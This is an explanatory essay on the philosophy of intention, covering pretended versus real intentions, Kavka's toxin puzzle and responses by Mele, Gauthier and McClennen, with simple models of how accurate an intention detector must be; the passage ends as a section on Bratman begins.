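# Pretending to Intend and Really Intending: How Good Can Evidence of an Intention Be?

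## What an intention is, and what would count as evidence of one

An intention is the state a person is in once they have settled what they are going to do. Other people often care about it because they have to act before the person does. When a lender hands over money in January that is due back in June, the lender can only ask whether the borrower means to repay, and the borrower has a motive to say yes either way. Philosophers of action and decision theorists have studied the same situation in stranger cases, including nuclear deterrence and a prize for intending to drink a toxin. They want to know how far someone could fake an intention in front of a well-equipped observer, and how good the observer's evidence could ever get.

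A borrower who says "I'll pay you back in June" presents himself as having an intention. This is his *purported intention*, whether or not he has it. If he lacks it and behaves so as to make the lender believe he has it, his conduct is a *pretence*. A lender who says "If you miss the payment, I'll take your car" expresses a *conditional intention*, an intention to do something if a stated event occurs. If the lender doesn't intend to take the car, the threat is a *bluff*. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, counts a conditional intention as realised if its condition never comes about. This is awkward for anyone studying threats, because when the borrower pays on time, the record is the same whether the threat was earnest or a bluff.

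A *detector* is any person or instrument that indicates whether someone has a given intention, such as a shrewd loan officer, a questionnaire or a brain scanner. Suppose a lender has a very good detector and lends to anyone who really intends to repay. A borrower would then benefit from having the intention, apart from anything he gained or lost by repaying. Such a benefit is a *reason to intend*. Repaying, if we leave courts and reputation aside, only costs him money. Most of the trouble in this subject arises because he benefits from intending to repay but not from repaying.

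### What an intention does

Most later work starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of larger, partial plans. An intention helps an agent plan ahead partly by settling a question. Someone who intends to go to the library this afternoon sees "the question of whether to go as settled" (Bratman, quoted in Makowski's 2016 *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*) and tends not to reopen it. Bratman called this stability or inertia. The person keeps the intention by default unless something new turns up, and it controls what they do when the time comes.

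Intentions vary in how stable they are. Some people reconsider a plan after a slight surprise, and others only after a drastic one. A lender therefore has reason to ask how firmly the borrower intends to repay, and a yes-or-no detector doesn't measure this.

Intentions also shape the rest of a person's planning. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of a Sunday flight home to San Francisco. Because he intends to catch it, he has to work out how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the afternoon limousine and chooses between a cab and a bus. Similarly, a borrower who intends to repay in June has to work out where the money will come from, and he drops the holiday that would use it up.

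A wish does none of this. Bratman points out that he can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, without being irrational. It would be irrational to intend both. A strong wish combined with an expectation is still not an intention. A borrower may want to repay more than he wants anything else, notice that he has always repaid in the past, and still be undecided about whether to repay this time. Some philosophers deny that intention must be a separate state of mind. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older view that pairs of desires and beliefs are enough to explain it. Both sides want to explain the same facts about planning and conduct, so the dispute matters less to the lender than to someone building a scanner, who has to know what to scan for.

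An intention can fail in a different way from a prediction. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* opened the modern debate, observed that if a person fails to do what they intended, and had no false belief about how to do it, the mistake is in the performance, not the judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Donald Davidson thought the best argument for distinguishing intention from belief was that they rest on different reasons. With the loan, for example, a credit agency forecasts repayment from income and past defaults, while the borrower decides by asking whether repaying is worth doing.

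A declaration is different because it is a public act that anyone can perform. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) describes promises as "documented apparent intentions" and deceptions as promises without the intention. On their account, a promise affects the people who hear it, who may adjust their plans, and the promiser, whose reputation now depends on the outcome. That gives the lender some reason to listen, since a borrower with a good reputation would put it at risk by lying. A borrower who expects never to need another loan risks much less by making the same promise.

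### Intention and belief

What the borrower expects to happen in June also limits what he can intend in January. If he is sure that he will not repay, he hardly seems to intend to repay. The *belief constraint* is the claim that one cannot intend an act while believing that one will not do it. This weak form leaves room for doubt, so a borrower with no firm view about June can satisfy it. On the strong form, he must believe that he *will* repay. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, calls this the Strong Belief Thesis, and lists H. P. Grice, Gilbert Harman and David Velleman among its supporters and Davidson and Alfred Mele among its opponents. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, go further and hold that an intention simply is a belief that one will act, reached by practical reasoning. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, takes a middle position,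 on which anyone who intends to act believes that they will, but the intention is not even partly a belief.

Ordinary speech gives the strong form some support. Grice noticed that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds peculiar, as it would if intending included believing. But the strong form has trouble with people who are unsure they will do what they intend. Bratman imagines a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows he tends to go onto autopilot once he is on the bike, and so has no belief that he will stop. In another example, a man intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no idea whether he can.

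Harman answered that such people intend only to *try*. Brunero has a good reply, using the man who thinks that he will lift the log only if he bends his knees. If the man has no intention of bending them, his planning has plainly gone wrong. But he can try to lift the log with straight legs, and perhaps did so last time and failed, so if he intended only to try, there would be nothing to criticise. He seems to be planning to actually lift it, despite his doubts. Velleman instead distinguishes two senses of "intend", one for plans whose outcome the agent regards as settled and one for goals that the agent merely pursues, and says that the strong form holds only for plans. That may save the thesis, but it limits the thesis to some of what people call intentions.

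The choice affects who passes a test. A borrower with seasonal work might honestly say that he means to repay but isn't sure he can. A detector that looked for a belief in future repayment would fail him, and most lenders would think the detector was wrong. The weak form is safer, and it is all that Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle requires, which offers a prize for intending to do something one expects not to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records a more cautious suggestion, that forming an intention makes a person more confident of acting than they would otherwise have been, but not always confident enough to believe they will act.

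The belief constraint can be a claim about what is possible or about what is rational. Bratman states a narrow rule of rationality: a person cannot *rationally* intend to do what they believe they *cannot* do. A muddled borrower could break that rule and still have the intention. If the constraint instead says what an intention is, even a muddled borrower could not have an intention that violates it.

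### Three ways of falling short

The plain fraudster acts as if he intends to repay a loan, though he has decided not to and knows it. He signs the contract, asks sensible questions about the interest rate and sets up a standing order from an account that he plans to empty.

A different borrower deceives himself. He tells the lender that he means to repay, and he believes it. He is an example of something Brunero remarks on while arguing for another point, that a person can apparently believe they intend something without intending it. A test for lies will find none. But he makes no plans for repaying. He never asks where the money will come from, and he cheerfully agrees to one purchase after another that will make repayment impossible. From the outside, he may be hard to tell from someone who really intends to repay but is bad at managing money.

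Suppose a borrower knows that the lender's detector works only on the day of signing. On Monday he resolves, as sincerely as he can, to repay in June, but he also plans to drop the resolve on Tuesday, when the money has reached his account. While he has Tuesday's plan in mind, he has not settled that he will repay, so he does not intend to. He could reply that all intentions are revocable, and Bratman agrees that they are, but being ready to reconsider if circumstances change is different from planning to give up on a set date. If he also expects his plan to work, he believes that he will not repay, and even the weak belief constraint then rules the intention out. His best hope is to forget Tuesday's plan altogether, but then he is either deceiving himself or has come to really intend repayment.

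All three borrowers lack something that the genuine borrower has. It is harder to say whether a pretender could copy all of the genuine state, and the answer depends on what pretending is.

### Meaning to repay, and repaying

A lender may want to know whether a borrower intends to repay or whether he will repay, and these are different facts. A borrower may sincerely intend to repay but then lose his job, forget the date, or change his mind when the bill arrives. Another may plan from the start to disappear but repay in full because his employer deducts the instalments from his wages, or because he later changes his mind. The lender would be wrong to conclude from the repayment that this second borrower was honest all along.

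Evidence that a borrower will repay a loan may reveal little about whether he intends to, and vice versa. A steady salary makes repayment more likely, but it is almost no evidence of intent, since dishonest borrowers have salaries too. Turning down a cheap holiday because of the June payment is evidence that he intends to repay, but it does little to show that he will keep his job. A long record of repaid loans is evidence both that he intends to repay and that he will.

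The borrower's intention is itself evidence about what will happen. T. M. Scanlon, as Makowski notes, calls this the "predictive significance of intent". The intention adds to what the lender could work out from the borrower's wants and circumstances because intentions are stable. Bratman argues that it is often reasonable to carry out an earlier intention, even one that the person would have abandoned on reconsidering. Reconsidering takes time and upsets other plans, so people mostly follow habit and don't do it. If borrowers reconsidered every day, a lender could ignore what they intended when they borrowed and just predict what would tempt them later.

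Evidence of an intention is hard to get. The planning that Bratman describes is the obvious evidence, but a pretender can copy any single piece of it, and is deterred mainly by what he would have to give up. Forgoing one holiday to secure a large loan may well be worth it to him. Visible effort can mislead as well. Bratman imagines someone playing two linked video games, one with each hand, who knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both targets. The player tries hard to hit each target. Bratman denies that he intends to hit target one and also intends to hit target two, because he would then be intending what he knows to be impossible, whereas his strategy is perfectly sensible. Some philosophers reply that he does have both intentions and that consistency is not always required. If Bratman is right, someone can work towards a result without intending it. Some intentions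 also leave nothing to observe until the moment comes, such as an intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation.

### How good a detector is

Suppose a lender tests a detector on a large group of borrowers and knows which of them really mean to repay. The *hit rate* is the share of real intentions that the detector reports as real. If it passes 95 of 100 borrowers who mean to repay, the hit rate is 95 per cent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of pretended intentions that it reports as real. If it passes 10 of 100 pretenders, the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent. The lender needs both figures to judge the detector, because a loan officer who believed everybody would have a perfect hit rate and the worst possible false-alarm rate. The *base rate* is the share of borrowers presented to the detector who really mean to repay. The lender needs it to judge how far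 to trust a favourable report.

It is hard to score the detector because the lender's records show who repaid but not who intended to. If the lender scores the detector against them, it will count the honest borrower who lost his job as a fraud and the fraud whose wages were docked as honest. A detector could therefore be excellent at identifying intentions and still get a mediocre score.

These terms let us ask two questions precisely. The first is whether a pretence can get past a near-certain detector, one with a hit rate close to 100 per cent and a false-alarm rate close to zero. These rates do not answer the question, because a false-alarm rate is an average over some collection of pretences, and a person who knows how the detector works and has prepared for it may do far better than average. The second is how certain we can in principle be about an agent's commitments, however good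 the instruments become. Even with a flawless reading in January, the lender knows only what the borrower intends in January, and the borrower has until June to change his mind.

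## The toxin puzzle: a detector assumed never to err

A flawless detector could tell a lender whether a borrower intends to repay, but it would not help the borrower form that intention. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, invented a case in which the only difficulty is forming the intention. An eccentric billionaire shows a contestant a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but would not threaten her life or have lasting effects. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to be paid, and she is free to change her mind once she has the money.

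The contestant's husband, a biochemist, confirms what the toxin does, and her daughter, a lawyer, checks the documents. A brain scanner designed by "the great Doctor X" will determine whether she has the intention. Kavka makes the contestant a cognitive scientist, a materialist and a former student of Doctor X, so that she has "no doubt" that the machine will read her correctly. Her certainty doesn't settle how accurate the machine is, but it is enough to affect what she does, because she won't try to fool a machine she thinks is infallible.

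### Trying to win

She signs gladly, expecting to collect the money and leave the toxin alone. Then she notices that if she is still thinking this way at midnight, she won't be intending to drink. She thinks she may have to drink it after all, and that a million dollars is worth a day of illness. If she could go on believing that she had to drink the toxin to get the money, she would have no trouble intending to drink it. But by ten in the morning the money will either be in her account or not, she will know which, and nothing she does in the afternoon can change that.

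So she decides that she will intend tonight to drink the toxin and then change her mind after midnight. Like the borrower who planned to drop his resolve on Tuesday, she has not settled on drinking it. Kavka says that at most she intends to intend to drink it.

Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she give herself a reason to drink. She could promise someone who would never release her from the promise. She could sign an agreement to give everything she owns, including the million, to her least favorite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. These schemes would probably work. With a hitman waiting, she would intend to drink the toxin much as people intend to take nasty medicine. But her daughter has read the contract carefully, and it forbids such outside incentives, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and forgetting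 the main facts of the situation.

Without these bans the case would be too easy. An incentive would give her a reason to drink, hypnosis would bypass her reasons, and forgetting would remove the knowledge that makes the intention hard to form. Kavka wants to know whether she can form the intention in the usual way, with that knowledge. He allows that a promise to herself could help if she took pride in never releasing herself from such promises, but she doesn't.

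On her own, she tries to persuade herself that drinking is necessary after all. She remembers Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick learned from the physicist William Newcomb and published in 1969. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, retells it with a brain scan. An evil genius gives you an envelope with a cheque in it, which is yours to keep, and you decide whether to give her £1,000. Years ago she scanned your brain and predicted your decision, and if she predicted that you would pay, she made the cheque out for £1,000,000. Paying now cannot change the cheque. But if her predictions are good, most people who pay find a million pounds, and some philosophers count that as a reason to pay.

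The contestant hopes to find a similar pattern in the billionaire's past offers. If earlier contestants had won when and only when they drank, she might treat drinking as a condition of winning. Her nephew, a private investigator, discovers that nobody has had the offer before. Kavka adds an alternative that is worse for her, in which past winners drank less often than past losers.

As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters "I will drink that toxin" over and over. Kavka doesn't tell us whether she wins. He claims only that forming the intention without exotic tricks would be impossible or extremely difficult for her. The difficulty is odd, because people form intentions all day long and she is well able to drink the toxin. Fear of the illness isn't the obstacle, since she would willingly be ill for a day if being ill were what earned the money.

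### Reasons to intend and reasons to drink

If an intention were an inner performance or a command to oneself, the contestant could simply produce one at midnight. She could also do so if intending were just deciding, and deciding were an act of will fully under her control. Kavka concludes that intentions are instead dispositions to act that are based on reasons to act, meaning features of the act, or of its possible consequences, that the agent values. The contestant has a very strong reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so she has no basis for a disposition to drink. Muttering an order to herself doesn't help, because she has no reason to obey it.

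Kavka compares intention with belief. If offered a million dollars to believe that the moon is a cheese, most people would very much want to believe it but would get no closer to doing so. He thinks our reasons for action constrain our intentions just as our evidence constrains our beliefs.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, sets the argument out in numbered steps, which makes it easier to see where someone might resist. What the contestant does tomorrow afternoon cannot affect whether she has won. So she will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a substantial reason not to. She recognises all this tonight. Nobody can intend to do what they rightly believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do. Therefore she cannot form the intention, and cannot win. Most of this follows from the billionaire's timetable,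 and the doubtful step is the general claim about what nobody can intend. Levy also blocks a tempting shortcut. One might say that forming the intention is plainly rational, given what it pays, and so must be possible. But an intention can be worth having and still be out of reach, and whether this one is out of reach is the very thing in dispute. (David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational person can form it honestly, and Bratman denies it.)

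Kavka had met the same conflict earlier in writing about nuclear deterrence, where the intentions were conditional. We judge an intention partly by what having it brings and partly by whether the intended act makes sense. Usually the two judgements agree. When they don't, Kavka says, the rationality of the act, the rationality of the intention, or the agent's grasp of the facts has to be sacrificed. A contestant who wrongly thought that she had to drink the toxin to get paid would probably win the million dollars without effort, though she would also be ill for a day.

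### What the scanner settles

Kavka assumes that there is a definite fact at midnight about whether the contestant intends to drink, that this fact is present in her brain, and that Doctor X's machine can read it. The second assumption is natural for the contestant, who is a materialist, but someone could question it. On Bratman's account, an intention is partly a matter of its later effects, such as resisting reconsideration and guiding planning. If having an intention depended on how the next twelve hours went, no scan at midnight could detect it, however precise. Kavka therefore has to assume that the tendency to stay settled already exists at midnight in a form the machine can detect. He also has to assume that the answer is yes or no, although people are often only half settled.

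Doctor X's scanner detects a present state, whereas the evil genius in Newcomb's problem predicts an act. Anyone who acts contrary to the genius's prediction shows that it was wrong. But a winner who pours the toxin down the sink doesn't show that the scanner erred, because she may have intended at midnight to drink it and changed her mind at noon. Burgess (2012) argues that the two puzzles have an important similarity, and both do tie the money to something settled before the act. However, only the genius can check her scanner against what people did. The billionaire is like the lender, who couldn't use repayment records to score a detector of intentions.

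Outward pretence wouldn't affect the scanner's reading, even if the contestant announced her resolve, cleared her diary for the day after and bought medicine for the nausea. But she could still pretend inwardly. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, considers a contestant who is convinced that she won't drink. It may seem that such a person surely doesn't intend to drink, although she might "pretend to intend - even to herself". Doctor X's machine would detect no intention, even if she had convinced herself that she had one. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces the scanner with a "brain scanning lie detector". This changes the test substantially, because a contestant who had deceived herself could pass by saying what she believed to be true.

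But the scanner doesn't explain why the real intention is so hard to form. Suppose there were no scanner, the billionaire trusted the contestant's word, and she were so honest that she would claim the money only if she really had the intention at midnight. She would find the intention just as hard to form. The scanner only prevents what most people would otherwise do, which is to falsely say that they intend to drink, then take the money.

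### Ted, who will drink the toxin anyway

To find out what is stopping her, Mele adds condition C, which requires the contestant to be convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink the toxin the next day. This excludes people with a heroic commitment to doing whatever they have intended. They might well form the intention, but their commitment would give them a reason to drink, and they would know it.

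One idea is to make yourself so irrational overnight that you would drink the toxin for no reason. Mele points out that even irrational people have reasons when they act intentionally. A better method is to forget. Fred arranges for the toxin to be in his afternoon tea, and for himself to have forgotten about it by then. At midnight he can intend to drink the toxin unintentionally while sipping his tea, though he is convinced that he will have no reason to drink it. Fred doesn't collect the prize, because the contract forbids forgetting. But he has the intention, so Mele concludes that not all intentions rest on reasons for the intended act. A defender of Kavka could still say that this is a special kind of intention, since Fred will not drink the toxin intentionally even if everything goes to plan. Mele accepts that the case leaves this reply open, so he looks for a case in which someone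 will drink the toxin intentionally.

He imagines Ted, who drinks any liquid toxin nearby. At first Ted mistook toxins for water or iced tea, and when he grew more careful he began drinking them in his sleep. The cause is an evil genius who is determined to make Ted drink every non-lethal toxin near him, and who will step in unless Ted is going to drink it intentionally. The billionaire, who doesn't know this, makes Ted the usual offer. Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to and collect a million dollars.

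Ted has no more reason to drink than the ordinary contestant has, but he is sure that he will drink, while she is sure that she won't. The weak belief constraint therefore rules out her intention to drink but not his.

Then Ted begins to worry. He learned from Davidson and Alvin Goldman, whom he studied in philosophy, that people do things intentionally only if they do them for a reason. He will have no reason to drink, so it seems that he will drink unintentionally, as usual. And he can hardly intend to drink if he thinks it inevitable that he won't do so intentionally. Mele solves this problem by giving Ted a second peculiarity. Ted never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, and he would do that only for a reason. An ordinary winner would have an excellent reason to abandon her intention, because she would escape a day's illness, but Ted would escape nothing by abandoning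 his. He can therefore expect his intention to last until the afternoon and lead him to drink intentionally. He decides to drink the toxin in a milk shake in his kitchen at 12:01 p.m., and goes to bed sure that he will get the money.

It may still seem mysterious how the prize could lead Ted to form the intention. Mele compares Ted with someone who has to pick between two equally good options, perhaps by tossing a coin. Ted will drink either intentionally or unintentionally, and he doesn't care which. If a coin toss can settle a choice between such options, the offer of a million dollars can also settle Ted's.

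Mele concludes that it is possible to win the money, and even that Ted's intention is rational, since he has an excellent reason to form it and little or no reason not to. Mele is less hopeful about ordinary people. If they are convinced that they will have no reason to drink, and they reflect at all, they will also be convinced that they won't even try. On a plausible view of intention, that conviction is incompatible with intending to drink. (He sets unconscious intentions aside.) Mele also concludes from how peculiar Ted had to be that the normal connection between intentions and reasons for acting is not loose. If it were, a much less bizarre character could have won.

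Ted's case therefore refutes Kavka's diagnosis as a general account of intentions, because his reason to intend does what Kavka said such a reason could not do. It leaves Kavka's pessimism about the ordinary contestant intact. Her lack of a reason to drink still matters, but in Mele's account it matters because it convinces her that she won't try. The case also offers no hope to a pretender, since Ted wins by having the intention, which the scanner correctly detects. But the billionaire gets very little information about the afternoon for his money, because Ted was going to drink the toxin whatever the scan showed.

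Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, agrees that Ted wins but offers a different explanation. He distinguishes the reasons that justify an act from the motives that explain it. For example, people want to know the motive for a terrible crime even though it won't justify the crime. On his view, nobody can intend an act while believing they will have no motive that could explain their doing it intentionally. The ordinary contestant believes this about drinking the toxin tomorrow afternoon. Ted doesn't, since he can say that he will drink because he has formed the intention and has no reason to revoke it. Rudy-Hiller concedes that this is hard to accept, and defends it by pointing to people who do something out of sheer wilfulness, merely because they have decided to.

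This is probably no deeper than Mele's account. If an intention can serve as its own motive, the ordinary contestant might hope to form one tonight and let it move her tomorrow. She can't, because she would have every reason to revoke it and expects that she would. That expectation is again a belief about what she will do. Rudy-Hiller is more persuasive when he answers the worry that nobody can intend what they think will happen anyway. His example, which involves no evil genius, is Laura, who has Tourette syndrome and realises during a boring philosophy talk that she will start cursing within a minute. She decides to curse at once, perhaps to gain a sense of control or to stop the talk. She intends something that she regards as inevitable.

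Philosophers still disagree about why we seem unable to form the intention, and Semerani (2025) compares rival accounts in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*. Non-philosophers may not even feel that it is impossible. *Toxic intentions* (2024) reports three experiments based on the puzzle, and their results suggest that people regard intentions as no less voluntary than decisions. The results also count against the idea that an intention, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires a reason to act. But this is evidence about people's concept of intention, and it doesn't show that any of the participants could have passed Doctor X's test.

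### A scanner that makes mistakes

Suppose now that the scanner sometimes errs and that the contestant knows how often. Let M be the prize and c the cost of the illness, in dollars. Write h for the scanner's hit rate and f for its false-alarm rate. Someone who really intends to drink may still change her mind the next day, so let d be the chance that she actually drinks. On average, a real intention is then worth

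hM − dc,

while a pretence is worth

fM,

because the pretender never drinks. The real intention pays more when hM − dc is greater than fM, which is to say when

h − f > dc/M.

If the prize is $1,000,000, the contestant would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, and everyone who really intends to drink does drink (d = 1), then the right-hand side is 0.01. The scanner therefore has to pass real intentions only slightly more often than pretences. The figures below show this, with the last column giving the share of passes that would be real if half of all contestants were sincere.

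| Hit rate (h) | False-alarm rate (f) | Worth of a real intention | Worth of a pretence | Real intentions among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $490,000 | $500,000 | 50% |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 50.5% |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | $540,000 | $500,000 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | $940,000 | $100,000 | 90% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | $990,000 | $0 | 100% |

Setting d at 1 is the assumption least favourable to sincerity. If half of the sincere contestants changed their minds after midnight, the gap would need to exceed only 0.005. A contestant cannot reduce the required gap to zero by planning to change her mind, because she would then lack the intention and could expect only fM. A worse illness requires a larger gap. With d at 1, the gap has to exceed 0.6 if she would pay $600,000 to avoid the illness. If she would pay more than the prize, no scanner could make it worth her while to intend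 to drink and then do it.

Wapner published a similar model in which the machine is a lie detector. He therefore has to allow for people who intend to drink but deny it, hoping the machine will catch them lying. He also assumes that anyone who intends to drink will do so. In his example, the illness costs $100,000, and the machine recognises 90 per cent of true statements and 80 per cent of lies. A contestant who intends to drink and says so can expect $800,000, and one who falsely claims to intend it can expect $200,000. The formulas above give the same figures when h is 0.9 and f is 0.2. Wapner likewise finds that a machine slightly better than chance is good enough if the illness costs little.

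He nonetheless calls his model a failure, because it recommends something that a rational person cannot do. In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, van Hees and Roy (2007) argue that standard decision theory cannot account for a case in which it is rational to form an intention but not to carry it out, and they modify the theory to accommodate it. The table above has the same weakness. It treats a real intention as an option that the contestant can simply choose, when the puzzle is whether she can. It shows which state she would be better off in at midnight, but not how she could get into it.

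Suppose that nearly all contestants are like Kavka's and cannot form the intention. They can only pretend or go home, and pretending is worth something unless f is zero. With h at 0.95 and f at 0.10, a pretender can expect $100,000, so many will turn up, and one who trained against the machine might do better still. If one contestant in a hundred is sincere, more than nine in ten of those who pass will be pretenders. The few who really intend to drink can still expect $940,000 each, far more than they would get by pretending. Even a weak detector can make sincerity more profitable than pretending, because h has to exceed f by only a hundredth. But as long as pretenders keep coming, f must be zero for the billionaire to be certain that someone who passes is sincere.

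## Can a rational person form the intention honestly?

The billionaire would have less to fear from pretenders if rational people could intend to drink the toxin. A contestant who can form that intention and keep it has no need to fake it, since the real intention pays better even when the scanner is mediocre. The billionaire could also expect her to drink in the afternoon. If no rational person can form the intention, an accurate scanner will pass only contestants who are irrational, have misunderstood the offer, or have been altered in some way. The billionaire would then need to know which of these explained a contestant's pass before he could predict whether she would drink.

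Most philosophers on both sides accept that it is irrational to intend an act if you are in a position to know that the act will be irrational. Beddor (2019), in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, calls this the Irrationality of Intending the Irrational. Bratman's linking principle is similar, and Gauthier also holds that a rational agent cannot intend what she believes she will have no reason to do. They disagree about whether drinking the toxin would be rational when the afternoon comes. If it would be, a clear-headed contestant can intend it at midnight as easily as she intends to go to the dentist, but if it would not be, she cannot rationally intend it.

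### Gauthier's two farmers

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that drinking would be rational. He begins with two neighbouring farmers who would each do better by harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care what happens to his neighbour. Once the neighbour has helped him, helping in return would take effort and gain him nothing. The neighbour can work this out, so he doesn't help, and each harvests alone. The first farmer can't get help by lying, because Gauthier makes the neighbour a good judge of sincerity and the farmer a poor deceiver.

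Gauthier thinks the farmer is mistaken about his reasons. If the farmer judges each act only by its consequences, he loses opportunities that depend on what other people expect him to do later. Gauthier would instead judge a way of deliberating by how well a person's life goes when he uses it, including both the opportunities it opens up and the acts it leads to.

This gives the farmer a test to apply when the time comes to act. He asks whether he has already done something he could not have done while intending to back out. Giving a sincere assurance counts, but buying a plane ticket doesn't, because someone can buy one without intending to use it. If he has done such a thing, he compares the best life he can now have while keeping his commitment with the life he would have expected if he had never made it. If keeping it is at least as good, he should keep it. If it is worse, the commitment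 was foolish, and he should do whatever is now best for him.

Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with having made none, rather than with having made the best one. He imagines a buyer who offers $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50. If the thing is worth $100 to the buyer, he should still pay the full amount. Nobody would deal with a buyer who felt free to default whenever he decided he had offered too much.

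In Gauthier's version of the toxin story, the donor pays if he believes at midnight that the contestant sincerely intends to drink, and he is notoriously shrewd about intentions. With the same prize and cost of illness as before, her possible outcomes are these:

| Course | Prize | Cost of illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intend to drink, and don't drink | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Intend to drink, and drink | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $990,000 |
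| Intend to drink, then change her mind | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The last course pays best, but she can't choose it as a plan, because planning to change her mind would mean not intending to drink. So the best plan she can choose is to intend to drink it and then drink it.

Kavka and Gauthier accept the same figures but disagree about which two to compare when the afternoon comes. Kavka compares $990,000 with $1,000,000 and concludes that she has no reason to drink. Gauthier compares $990,000 with the $0 she would have had without the commitment, and concludes that she should drink.

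Gauthier supports his choice by comparing it with a gruesome alternative. Suppose she could spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If this would convince the donor, and she had no better means, the night would be worth enduring for the million dollars. Making up her mind to drink would win the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too. His critics can grant that making up her mind would be better if she could do it, but object that she would still have a choice at eight, which the couch would take away. Gauthier answers that an account of rationality is a poor one if she has to outwit her own reason to get what she wants. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

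Gauthier returned to the case in *Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle*, published in a 1998 volume of essays for Kavka. According to Rudy-Hiller, Gauthier agrees that nobody can intend to drink the toxin without expecting to have a reason to drink it, but he holds that the contestant will have one, because drinking is part of the best course of action open to her.

### When Gauthier would let her off

Gauthier's agent doesn't keep every commitment, which matters to anyone who wants to predict her from a scan. Gauthier adds chance to the harvest. If the neighbour doesn't help, the farmer's life goes as well as 5 on some scale. If they help each other, there is a probability of 0.8 that he ends up with 8 and a probability of 0.2 that he ends up with 0. He will know which before he has to return the help. On average, helping each other is worth

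0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4,

so in advance he would gain by giving an assurance and keeping it whatever happens. But if he turns out to be unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0, which is worse than the 5 he would have had with no assurance. Gauthier's test releases him. He knows this beforehand, so he can sincerely promise help only on condition that he is lucky.

That isn't enough for the neighbour, who gets 9 by working alone, 10 if he gives and receives help, and 0 if he gives help but receives none. A conditional assurance is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he declines. The farmer misses a bargain that would have suited them both because he can't sincerely offer the unconditional assurance it requires.

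Threats do worse on the same test. Suppose two farms share a lane, and one farmer wants to stop helping to maintain it. The other threatens to let the lane go to ruin, although he would rather maintain it alone than lose it. He would have to carry out the threat only if his neighbour ignored it, and doing so would then leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he shouldn't carry it out. Knowing this, he can't sincerely make the threat. An assurance is different because he would have to keep it only after it had got him what he wanted.

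Gauthier softens both results by allowing for policies. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one competitor's price cut and still be better off than if it had no policy of retaliating. It can then rationally retaliate, and sincerely threaten to. But no policy can justify a threat that would be utterly disastrous for the person who made it to carry out, however unlikely it was that they would have to. Gauthier acknowledges that this undermines his own earlier defence of deterrence.

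A contestant who reasons in Gauthier's way would therefore drink the toxin the billionaire described, but not if she learned, on the morning she was due to drink it, that it would do her two million dollars' worth of harm.

### McClennen's resolute planner

In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen reaches the same conclusion about the toxin by a different argument, which contrasts sophisticated and resolute planners. A sophisticated planner predicts what she will prefer at each later point and discards any plan she would not then carry out. At midnight she sees that in the afternoon she will prefer to avoid the illness, which is worth $10,000 to her, so she discards the plan to drink and gets nothing. A resolute planner ranks whole plans when she makes them and later acts on the one she chose. She ranks $990,000 above $0, so she intends to drink, and she drinks.

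McClennen sees a coordination problem between the woman at midnight and the same woman in the afternoon. They can get $990,000 if the later self acts on the earlier self's plan, but they get nothing if the later self does as she likes and the earlier self knows she will. A resolute planner needs no couch or hitman, and McClennen counts saving the cost of such devices as an advantage of resolute choice.

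One objection, in lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), is that strong resolution leaves people too little agency when they act, as if they were machines locked into a plan. McClennen can answer that the resolute planner is free to pour the toxin away, and drinks it because she still accepts the reasoning behind her plan. The objection is stronger when things go badly. A farmer who stuck to the ranking he made in advance would keep an unconditional assurance even after chance had left him with 0, because the plan was worth 6.4 when he adopted it. Gauthier once defended a similar view, but by 1994 he thought that such a farmer would be ignoring what he had learned since adopting the plan.

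### Bratman on regret

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, from the same 1998 volume, Bratman looks for a position between sophistication and resolution. He thinks plans have some authority over later choices, but not enough to make it rational to drink the toxin.

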